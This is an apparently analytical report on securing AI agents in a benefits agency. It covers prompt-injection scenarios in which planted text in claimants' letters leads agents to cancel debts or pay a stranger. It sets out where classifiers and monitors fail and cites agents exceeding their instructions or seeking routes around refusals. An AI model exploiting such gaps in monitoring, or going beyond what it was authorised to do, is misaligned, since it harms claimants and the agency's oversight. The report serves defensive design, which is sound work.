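| CaMeL | *Beyond Instruction Override* | Under 2% | 13.3% of tasks completed without attacks |
| CaMeL | *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% reduced to 2.5% | Utility of 27.5% |
| CaMeL-style control | *INFUSE* | No clear reduction | Smaller loss than Progent |

The designs consistently do better in their designers' own tests than in tests by outsiders. Some of the gap may exist because outsiders adapted the designs badly, but an agency would also be adapting them and could make the same mistakes.

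### The right tool with the wrong account number

All four designs are better at controlling which tool an agent uses than at checking the details it gives the tool. Ji and colleagues showed this with a further test of CaMeL. The owner of the smart home asked the agent to admit his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the ID in it. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent let the attacker in even though it followed the correct plan.

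A benefits agency would face the same problem with refunds. Suppose Daniel has granted Rosa's waiver, and a payments assistant has to return the money already recovered from her, using the account number in her letter. If a planted instruction has led Rosa's agent to put a stranger's account number in the letter, the assistant will pay the stranger.

SEAgent's first rule would block the refund, but it would also block a legitimate one. Its rules can check whether an argument matches a pattern, such as an email address at an approved domain, but a pattern can't distinguish Rosa's account number from a stranger's because both have the same format.

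Progent could even write the mistake into its policy. Suppose the policy allows a refund to any account because nobody knew the account number at the start. After reading the letter, the policy model proposes allowing refunds only to the account named there. Progent accepts the change without requiring anyone's approval because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, and the agent is then permitted to pay only the stranger.

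FIDES can require important arguments to come from trusted sources while allowing others to come from untrusted ones. For example, an untrusted web page may supply the text of a message but not its recipient. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, CaMeL's policies applied the same rule to recipients and amounts. This rule would stop the refund to the stranger. But sometimes the correct value is only in the untrusted text. If Rosa has just changed banks, her new account number may appear only in her letter, and a strict system can't pay her. That may be one reason CaMeL completed so few tasks in that test.

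A trusted source can also be wrong. If Daniel mistypes a case number and enters Tomasz's, every label will still be "trusted". Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with the data.

The agency therefore has to compare the arguments with each other and with its own records. Before it refunds a debt $d$ in case $c$, the payment system could require:

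$$
\begin{aligned}
& \text{debtor}(d) = \text{claimant}(c) \\
\land\ & \text{amount} = \text{recovered}(d) \\
\land\ & \text{account} \in \text{confirmed}(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

To pass the test, a refund must equal the money already recovered, the person who owes the debt must be the claimant in the case, and the claimant must have confirmed the account. A general-purpose tool such as SEAgent or Progent can't check this without access to the agency's records. The test would catch a case number that doesn't belong with the debt, an inflated amount, and an account that appears only in a letter. It would not catch a stranger's account that Rosa's agent had already confirmed in her name, so the agency needs step-up approval when the account changes, before any refund is due.

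## How are elevation attempts detected?

When a policy check blocks a waiver, it stops one debt from being cancelled. The agency also needs to know that something tried to cancel the debt, and whether other attempts have succeeded. It can find out only if its systems were already keeping the right records.

### What the agency needs to record

Suppose Rosa's letter has misled Daniel's assistant, no check stopped the call, and her debt is gone. The table compares a log that covers only staff accounts with one that an investigator could use.

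| Question | Staff account only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Which person? | Daniel | Daniel |
| Which agent? | Not recorded | Daniel's assistant, with its version |
| Which role was in force? | Not recorded | Caseworker, with Rosa's case assigned to him |
| What had he asked for? | Not recorded | A summary of a letter |
| What else had the model read? | Not recorded | Rosa's letter, sent by her agent |
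| Which tool call? | Waiver in Rosa's case | Grant waiver, with the case number and amount |
| Which permission decision? | Not recorded | Allowed, under the rule for caseworkers |
| What was the result? | Debt cancelled | Debt cancelled |

Nothing in the middle column looks wrong, because granting waivers is Daniel's job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log an agent's call the same way as the user's own action. A token that names both the person and the agent fixes this. But even a log that named the assistant might look normal if Daniel sometimes used the assistant to record waivers he had decided on. The full record shows that Daniel had asked for a summary, but the assistant granted a waiver after reading a citizen's letter.

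The log can list what the model had read before it made the call, including the letter. That is enough to select the case for review, but it can't prove that the letter caused the call, because the log doesn't record the model's internal processing.

A July draft from the IETF (2026), a body that develops internet standards, sets seven minimum fields for audit records:

- the agent
- the person or system it acts for
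- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision on it
- the time and a reference that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that an IETF working group has since adopted and replaced with its own version. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the seven fields in the new version don't include the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A benefits agency that kept only these fields would know that an agent had changed an address, but might not know whose address it was or what it was changed to.

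*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a fuller sample log entry, which links each tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the token, and records which policy version allowed the call. With entries like this, an investigator could list everything Daniel's assistant did after it opened Rosa's letter.

Detailed logs can also harm the people they describe. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain personal data, the model's reasoning and details from tokens, which makes it a valuable target. The Government of Canada advises departments to log the type of each argument and to keep the actual value only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it. Case numbers and amounts meet that test, because without them nobody could tell that Rosa's agent had opened Tomasz's file. For Rosa's letter, a reference to the stored original is enough.

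### A log that the agent can't alter

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The systems that receive calls from Daniel's assistant should therefore write the log entries about it.

Software can also reveal later changes to a log. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain, as long as someone outside holds a copy of a later fingerprint. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

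Zhao illustrates the use of a second log with an invented company whose agent emails documents. The policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment beforehand. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorisation server has no approval on record. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. For a second email, the server's log has been lost, so nobody can tell whether it complied. In a third case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail system lists four.

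A benefits agency could make the same comparison every night. Let $W$ be the waivers in the debt system and $D$ the waivers that caseworkers have recorded as their decisions in the case system, each with its case number and amount. The waivers to investigate are those in $W$ that are missing from $D$:

$$U = W \setminus D$$

If the case system's records are complete, every waiver in $U$ lacks a decision. If some records have been lost, a waiver in $U$ may still be valid, and the agency has to ask the caseworker. The comparison works only if Daniel's assistant can't write to either list on its own. It finds the waiver hours after the event, which is usually soon enough to restore a debt but not always to recover a refund.

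### Violations and suspicious signs

Some signals show that an agent has broken a rule, while others show only that something unusual has happened. The same signal can belong to either group depending on the circumstances.

| Signal | Certain violation | Only suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A call outside the role | Rosa's agent sends a command to grant a waiver | None, if the roles are correct |
| Another route after a refusal | The second route is also forbidden | The form fails, and the agent tries a permitted upload page |
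| A claim of staff status | None, because words alone break no access rule | Rosa's agent writes that she is a caseworker |
| Requests for many people's records | A claimant's agent asks for files that its user has no right to see | Daniel's assistant opens 140 of his 150 cases in an hour |
| An agency action that traces back to citizen text | The debt system records a waiver that no caseworker decided on | Daniel approved the waiver after reading a summary of the letter |

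Confirming a violation shows what the agent did but not why. Rosa's agent may have sent the forbidden command because it followed a planted instruction, had a programming error, or was looking on its own for a way around a broken form.

Suspicious cases often have innocent explanations. Daniel is a caseworker, and he might mention it when he signs in to deal with his own benefit. A welfare adviser may represent 60 claimants and open all their files on the same day. The agency shouldn't punish anyone for these signals alone, but several together may justify a closer look. An agent that claims staff status, is refused and then tries three other routes deserves more attention than one that does only one of these things.

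### Classifiers that look for planted instructions

An agency can also screen the text its agents read with a prompt injection classifier, usually a small model, that scores each document or tool result and flags those that seem to contain an attack. A team can add one without changing the agent.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 of these classifiers on the kinds of records that agents receive from their tools. Liu collected clean records by running the correct tool calls for two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and tau-bench, without a language model, then added attacks and ran the same calls again. A third test, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

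The table gives results for five of the classifiers. It lists false alarms at each classifier's normal setting. To compare detection fairly, Liu adjusted each classifier to wrongly flag 1% of the clean texts in each test.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, tau-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, tau-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
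| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A good score on one test does not reliably predict a good score on another. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. It had not trained on the attacks in Liu's test, although they came from the same source as attacks in its training data. Horizon-Labs led both agent tests without training on either, because its training data had a similar form, namely records from tools with instructions planted in them.

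Letters from claimants probably resemble BIPIA's emails more than the database records in the other two tests. The classifiers that did best on records caught few of the BIPIA attacks, so an agency would have to test classifiers on its own documents rather than choose one from a published ranking.

False alarm rates also vary widely. The worst classifier flagged 93.1% of the clean tau-bench records. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that read "Password updated". At its normal setting, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, because one flagged record is enough to stop a task. False alarm rates on ordinary prose didn't predict the rates on these records. A classifier from ProtectAI flagged 1.2% of emails but 66.9% of the tau-bench records.

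Benefit letters may be especially difficult to screen. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its combined defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate texts. Most of the wrongly flagged texts contained language that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands. Honest waiver requests contain such language too, so a similar defence might flag much of Daniel's post.

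All of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a classifier would lower its detection rate.

### Monitors that watch what agents do

A monitor looks at the agent's actions instead of the text it reads. Surapani and colleagues describe monitors that compare the agent's tool calls with its normal behaviour, including their order, their arguments and the records they touch. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for steps in the wrong order and steps whose content doesn't fit together. If Daniel's assistant usually reads a file, drafts a summary and stops, a waiver after the summary would stand out.

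Detection results are uneven. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), *TraceAegis* reports an F1 score above 0.94 out of 1 (missed attacks and false alarms both lower the score). But *TraceAegis* needs labelled examples for every kind of task. Another monitor described in the same paper wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless activity.

A monitor can also use the user's request to predict which tool calls an agent should make. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a language model lists the calls a task should need and their order. Ordinary software then compares each call with that plan in a few millionths of a second. On recorded runs of an older agent, this cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of harmless tasks. The list of permitted tools provided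 most of the protection, while the rules about order caused the most false alarms.

In another configuration, a second model reviewed the flagged calls. It received the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the tools' outputs, so text planted in a document couldn't reach it through them. The reviewer took about 3.6 seconds per call and cleared 22–25% of the harmless calls and none of the more than 220 harmful ones. This reduced the share of harmless tasks that were flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%, so Daniel would still see a warning on about one in five.

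Like SEAgent, rule-based monitors depend on correct labels. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), detection on AgentDojo varied from 69.0% to 79.9% depending on how the testers classified the tools. Language models can recognise a wider range of suspicious behaviour than fixed rules can, but they add cost, delay and false alarms, according to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026).

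Monitors can miss an ordinary call with the wrong details. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a test with 374 corrupted calls that were correctly formatted and ran normally. The relevant part of the paper's monitor raised an alert in 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without corruption, so it was no better than chance. The test used inserted errors, not attacks, but a call with Tomasz's case number instead of Rosa's would look just as normal.

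### Twenty attempts in a million sessions

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when real attempts are rare. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose a national service handles $N$ = 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which $a$ = 20 contain an attempt at elevation. A classifier detects a share $d$ = 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags a share $f$ = 0.5% of the other sessions. The share of its alerts that are real is:

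$$\frac{ad}{ad + (N-a)f} = \frac{19}{19 + 4{,}999.9} \approx 0.4\%$$

The classifier produces 19 true alerts among about 5,019. A reviewer would have to read about 264 alerts to find one attempt.

Suppose the agency instead looks only at calls that its systems refused because they were outside the caller's role. This signal catches 12 of the 20 attempts and produces 100 false alarms. In each false alarm, an agent sent a forbidden call, but only because of a fault, such as an outdated button in the agency's software.

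| | Classifier on every session | Refused out-of-role calls |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts caught | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Reviewing time, at 10 minutes per alert | About 837 hours a day | About 19 hours a day |

The classifier finds seven more attempts but would require more than 110 full-time reviewers, while three people could review the refused calls. Reviewers who see 263 false alarms for every real attempt may also start to dismiss every alert. The systems have already blocked the 12 attempts found among the refused calls, whereas a classifier's alert may arrive after the debt has gone.

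The eight attempts that the refusals miss could be the most serious. They include cases like Rosa's letter, in which Daniel's role allows the waiver and no system refuses it. To look for these attempts, the agency could run the classifier only on sessions that led to an agency action. If there are 10,000 such sessions and they include all eight attempts, the classifier will produce seven or eight true alerts and about 50 false ones. The nightly comparison of waivers with decisions could find any attempts that cancelled a debt without a decision.

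The classifier would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to match the 100 false alarms on its own. Published tests are too small to demonstrate a rate that low. Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 clean tau-bench records, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, which would produce 2,000 false alarms a day at one record per session.

### What happens after an alert

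If the debt system detects that Daniel's assistant has tried to grant a waiver without his decision, the response can take five steps, each more disruptive than the last.

1. The debt system refuses the call and shows Daniel what the assistant tried to do.
2. The agency's software makes the assistant read-only. Daniel can still use it to find documents and can decide on the waiver himself.
3. If the assistant tries again, the authorisation server suspends its token. Daniel's own sign-in keeps working.
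4. Staff review the affected cases. They search the log for other actions that followed Rosa's letter, and for letters that contain the same sentence.
5. The agency notifies the people affected. It tells Rosa that her request is still undecided, and tells Tomasz if anyone has opened his file.

The third step works only if every system is notified of the suspension. Under the IETF draft, a system that is notified must stop relying on stored permission decisions. It should also end sessions, discard tokens or reduce permissions as needed. The Government of Canada wants the switch that stops an agent to be outside the agent. It suggests measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix the problem and the number of affected cases. An agency could practise taking these measurements before a real incident.

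Notification may have to go beyond the agency. If a commercial agent caused the problem, its maker and other agencies that accept the agent need to know. OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach, for example, kept Australian staff unaware of the flaw for about another month.

A violation that is certain justifies taking the first two steps automatically, and a repeated one justifies the third. A classifier's alert should normally lead only to a review, because in the illustration above, automatic suspension would interrupt about 5,000 harmless sessions a day to stop 19 attempts.

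### When the user has done nothing wrong

People may not know when their agents break a rule. In the case that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported, the gym customer hadn't explicitly approved removing a stranger from the waiting list. Rosa could be in the same position if she asked her agent only to request a waiver and it sent a command to cancel her debt.

The agency should therefore suspend her agent's token and leave her account open, so that she can finish the request on the website or by phone. Her benefit should continue, and the agency should use the date of her first attempt to decide whether she met any deadline. A refused call shouldn't put a fraud marker on her file, because it doesn't show what she wanted.

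The log can help the agency find the cause. If 40 people's agents send the same forbidden command in one week and all run on the same product, the product is a more likely cause than 40 separate attempts at fraud. The agency can then block that product and contact its maker. If only Rosa's agent sent the command, and the log shows that she asked for the same thing herself in a message on the agency's website, the agency can reasonably question her about it.

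Rosa needs to see the evidence as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Her agent's history could show that she asked it only to request a waiver, although the agency can't fully trust a record that software on her side keeps. If the history is missing, Zhao's rule for incomplete records applies, and the agency should leave open who is to blame.

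## What does least privilege cost the people who use and run the service?

When an agency suspends Rosa's agent, she has to finish the waiver request herself. Narrow permissions also have costs on days when nothing goes wrong:

- Tasks fail when an agent lacks a permission it needs. Daniel's assistant might leave a medical report out of a summary because it couldn't open the report.
- Confirmations take up time and attention, for claimants as well as staff.
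- Work waits. Rosa's request may sit overnight because the only person who can approve the next step has gone home.
- Somebody has to write the permissions, test them and update them whenever a tool or a job changes.
- Some people can no longer use the service. A claimant who relies on his daughter may be unable to confirm anything on a phone he doesn't own.

Surapani and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. They would measure wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks.

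### Asking for the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured several of these burdens in *MiniScope*. MiniScope is a program that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail or Slack. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls. MiniScope works out which permissions the plan needs, asks the user for any that are missing, and blocks any call the permissions don't cover.

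Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, more than one permission can authorise 24 of the 37 operations. Let $x_v$ be 1 if MiniScope requests permission $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $c_v$ be the number of operations that $v$ allows, and $V_e$ the permissions that would cover call $e$. MiniScope then solves:

$$\min \sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_e} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } e$$

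Suppose Daniel's assistant needs to list the letters in a case and open one. A "read case" permission allows five operations, and "manage case" allows 20, including waivers. Either would be enough for this task, so MiniScope requests the narrower one, "read case".

MiniScope added little delay. On invented requests that used several real applications, an agent took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 4.91 seconds without protection. When GPT-5 worked out the permissions instead, the same kind of task took 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more. These times don't include the wait for the user's answer.

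That answer can be "allow once", "allow this session", "always allow" or "don't allow". Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with four types of user to estimate how often people would have to answer. They report that 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation. The range apparently leaves out the user who always clicked "always allow", because that user soon saw no more prompts. The simulation involved no real people, so it can't show whether anyone would read the questions.

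Users have to give approval less often with MiniScope than with a system that requires it for every operation, because one approval covers a group of similar operations. One simulated user needed a quarter as many confirmations. The tradeoff is that MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it already has, for example by opening Tomasz's file under a general permission to read cases.

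The administrative work is harder to measure. Slack has 84 permissions for 247 operations. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although OpenAI presented it as read-only. If companies of this size request too much access, a benefits agency probably will too. An agency with 30 tools and 12 kinds of agent task has 360 combinations to allow or refuse, and each new tool adds 12.

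The agency also can't leave the choice of tools to the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents each picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

### When the system refuses a legitimate call

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic then added "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the riskier actions and people see far fewer prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless calls from employees' real work.

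Even a low rate adds up over a long task. If wrong refusals are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ calls is:

$$1 - 0.996^n$$

That is about 8% for a task with 20 calls and 33% for one with 100. Some designs lose much more. CaMeL left most tasks unfinished in outside tests, though SEAgent blocked few harmless tasks in its designers' own tests.

In Claude Code, a wrong refusal usually leads to only one retry because the agent looks for a safer way to do the same thing. A benefits agency can't count on this because there may be only one permitted way to file a waiver request, and an agent that searches for others may find the hidden command that changes a debt directly. The agency needs to tell Rosa's agent why it refused the call and give Rosa a way to reach a person.

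The check also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A benefits assistant told to "sort out Rosa's case" could likewise assume agreement that the user hadn't given. Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

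### Approving without reading

However, human review is often careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93%. On their own, these rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

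The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding prompts can make a system less safe because people learn from each harmless one that clicking "approve" ends the interruption and does no harm. By the time a dangerous prompt appears, they approve it out of habit.

Daniel would probably do better than the testers. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, while he knows his cases and has to answer for them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish results that favour auto mode. But an agency has no reason to assume caseworkers won't develop the habit.

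People tired of prompts also look for ways to avoid them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the permission prompts switched off. Daniel may not be able to switch his prompts off, but he could ask for a broader role than he needs, and his manager might agree to save time.

People seem to think more carefully when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual approval prompts. Some users may have wanted the program written differently, so greater care may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that Daniel should review one complete proposal for Rosa's debt instead of approving each step towards it.

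People can approve fewer steps and still pay attention to what an agent does. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent spends half an hour on a program, but a waiver takes effect in a moment, so Daniel would have no chance to interrupt it.

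### Rules that people set in advance

An agency could instead let people decide once and reuse that decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

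One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
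| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then usually said yes. Only 15 excessive actions ran because of an "allow" rule, while 133 ran because the user approved them when asked. These participants felt as much in control as the others did.

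After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Of the 109 people asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm the flight, an action classed as "excessive", 98 agreed.

In Yan's study, the group with the most prompts blocked the most. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that testers caught little after 50 prompts, but Yan's participants answered at most 18. Prompts may do harm only when people answer many of them, as they might over a full day.

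Rosa shouldn't have to decide whether her agent may grant waivers, because the benefits agency can forbid it for everyone. The agency can then ask her only about decisions that are hers to make, such as whether to file an appeal.

Yan also built software that sorts tools into such categories automatically. When a rule banned a category outright, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Staff would therefore still have to check the labels by hand, which adds to their administrative work.

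*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a compromise called Conleash, which turns each approval into a reusable rule with limits. With Conleash, one approval might let Daniel's assistant open any document in Rosa's file but none in Tomasz's. The 16 participants in a study chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when the permission had such limits as when it covered a whole tool. In 50 real sessions with 1,435 tool calls, Conleash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a limit. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it, but their preference is better evidence that they were comfortable with it than that they made good decisions.

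### Twenty minutes of Daniel's day

Suppose Daniel handles 40 cases a day and his assistant prepares two changes in each. If he has to confirm every change and takes 15 seconds each time, the confirmations take 20 minutes:

$$40 \times 2 \times 15 \text{ s} = 1{,}200 \text{ s} = 20 \text{ min}$$

If he confirms only the ten changes that are agency decisions, such as waivers, they take two and a half minutes:

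$$10 \times 15 \text{ s} = 150 \text{ s} = 2.5 \text{ min}$$

In an agency with 400 caseworkers, the difference is about 117 hours a day. The agency could also let Daniel keep his 20 minutes and spend two on each decision, which would give him time to open the letter as well as the summary.

With 80 prompts a day, he would reach the fiftieth in his 25th case. Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands by their fiftieth prompt. That figure may not apply to a caseworker, whose day has breaks that a coding session may lack, but with ten prompts a day he would never get near fifty.

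The other 70 changes would go through without his confirmation. If one in 1,000 of these is wrong, 400 caseworkers together will have about 28 wrong changes a day. The agency can accept that only if those changes do little harm and staff can undo them.

### Four ways to lower the cost

| Design | In Daniel's office | Saves | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only by default | The assistant reads and drafts, and Daniel enters every change | Most prompts and many permissions | Daniel's typing time |
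| Approval graded by consequence | The assistant corrects a postcode alone, but a waiver needs Daniel | Prompts about trivial changes | Somebody has to grade each action, and a wrong grade removes the check |
| Temporary extra access with later review | Daniel opens an unassigned file for an hour and gives his reason | Delay in urgent cases | Reviewers' time, and harm before the review |
| Reversible actions | Staff can restore yesterday's version of a record | Prompts about mistakes that are easy to fix | Building the undo function, which can't reach everything |

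In its 2026 guide, the Government of Canada recommends the first design. Agents should be able to view and draft by default, and should be allowed to edit, send or publish only for the step that requires it. Each agent should also display a permission label, such as "read only" or "draft only", with a short, plain-language list of what it can and can't do. Daniel could then see whether the waiver on his screen is a suggestion or something the assistant has already done. But a label doesn't restrict the agent, so the software has to enforce the same limits.

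ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Canadian guide advises departments to plan how much human oversight an agent will need and who will provide it, and to allow for reviewer fatigue. If Daniel's manager adds a checkpoint but doesn't reduce his caseload, Daniel will have an extra click to make and the agency will gain little oversight.

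According to the guide, people who hand over their work can also lose practice and become slower to notice mistakes. Under the read-only design, Daniel would at least still enter the decisions himself.

Temporary access suits work that nobody can plan. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that useful agents need authority that can change with the task, and that more consequential changes should be harder to make. Hospitals have long offered staff something similar, often called "break-glass" access. In an emergency, a doctor who gives a reason can open the record of someone who isn't their patient, and somebody can review the access afterwards.

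Exceptions to access limits can easily become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that hospital staff regularly used the exception in their record system, and that the log was too large for anyone to check for misuse.

That study is 20 years old and concerns people, but in any office, more use of emergency access means more time spent on review. If each of 400 caseworkers used it once a week, reviewers would have about 80 cases a day, which would take around 13 hours at ten minutes each. If each caseworker used it five times a day, the reviews would take more than 330 hours a day.

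Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A doctor may have only minutes to learn about an allergy, but most benefit decisions can wait until tomorrow. The exceptions include some families who are about to lose their homes. Hospitals also use emergency access mainly to read records, and a benefits agency shouldn't extend it to payments. Above all, an agent, unlike a doctor, has no career to lose if it abuses emergency access. It could claim an emergency hundreds of times an hour, perhaps because it followed instructions in a letter. Daniel should therefore have emergency access, but his assistant should not.

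Undoing a change is the least burdensome protection when it works. The Canadian guide suggests keeping earlier versions and offering undo options. Where a full undo is impossible, it suggests previews, approvals and ways to correct the result. It also recommends that lawyers identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate. Whether staff can reverse a change often depends on how quickly they notice it. They can restore Rosa's old address in the database, but they can't recall a letter that has already gone to the wrong house.

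An agency can combine these designs. Daniel's assistant could make small, reversible corrections on its own and have read-only access to everything else, while Daniel records the agency decisions himself. He would then see very few prompts and would focus on the cases where a mistake is serious.

### People who depend on helpers

Suppose Tomasz has poor eyesight, and his daughter manages his benefits online with his password. The agency then starts requiring his fingerprint to change his bank details. This protects him from a rogue agent, but his daughter can now change the details only when he is with her.

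She could register as his representative and sign in under her own name. But registration may require Tomasz to sign in and read several pages, which he can't do without her. Some people have helpers who change from week to week, such as volunteers at an advice centre. If each permission names one helper, one action and one case, somebody has to renew it at every visit. The agency therefore needs staff who can set up and change these permissions by telephone or in person.

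Others may rely on the agent as their helper. If the agency refuses her agent's call, Rosa can use the website instead, but a claimant who needs an agent because they can't read the official language may have to give up.

The studies of permission prompts provide little evidence about any of these people, because Yan recruited English-speaking US residents through an online testing service and Anthropic's participants were professional testers. An agency could learn more by using its own records to count how many people abandon a request at each confirmation, and by asking advice centres which steps their clients can't complete.

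### How far should governments go?

In their May 2026 guidance, the six cyber security agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Besides prompt injection, they are concerned that an error in one part of an agent system can spread to others, that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that rules written for human staff don't always fit software. They also think current tests are too immature to validate these systems reliably. Until the tests improve, they advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since removing an unnecessary form is safer than having an agent handle it.

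The United Arab Emirates plans to go much faster. Khaleej Times reports that it aims to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, and that more than 1,000 federal officials are working on the project. Officials stress the convenience of asking Mira, the planned assistant, for a service in one's own words instead of having to find the right office. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, presented the project as the latest step in a 30-year effort to make services easier, based on the view that citizens judge a government's efficiency by its services.

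Each side leaves out drawbacks that matter to the other. The security guidance doesn't estimate what people lose when a service stays slow or confusing. The account of Mira's launch gives no figures for expected errors, wrong refusals or the staff needed to review the agents' work. Mira's first services will include health services, which are sensitive.

The Emirati target also counts an agent that collects the documents for a residency application the same as one that issues the permit. The first could help many people while leaving the decision with an official, but the target gives departments no reason to prefer that kind of agent.

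Canada's cyber security centre co-wrote the warning, which, read strictly, would keep Daniel's assistant away from Rosa's file. But in its own guide, the Canadian government expects agents to retrieve files, check applications for completeness and make recommendations, mostly in narrow internal workflows, while accountable officials make the final decisions. It would extend an agent's permissions gradually as staff gain experience.

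The evidence on approvals fits the Canadian position best. An assistant that only reads and drafts needs few confirmations, so it avoids much of the fatigue of approving requests. But if people approve most of what they see, Daniel's approval is poor protection against an agent that can pay out money. A government that wants agents to make payments needs stronger checks.

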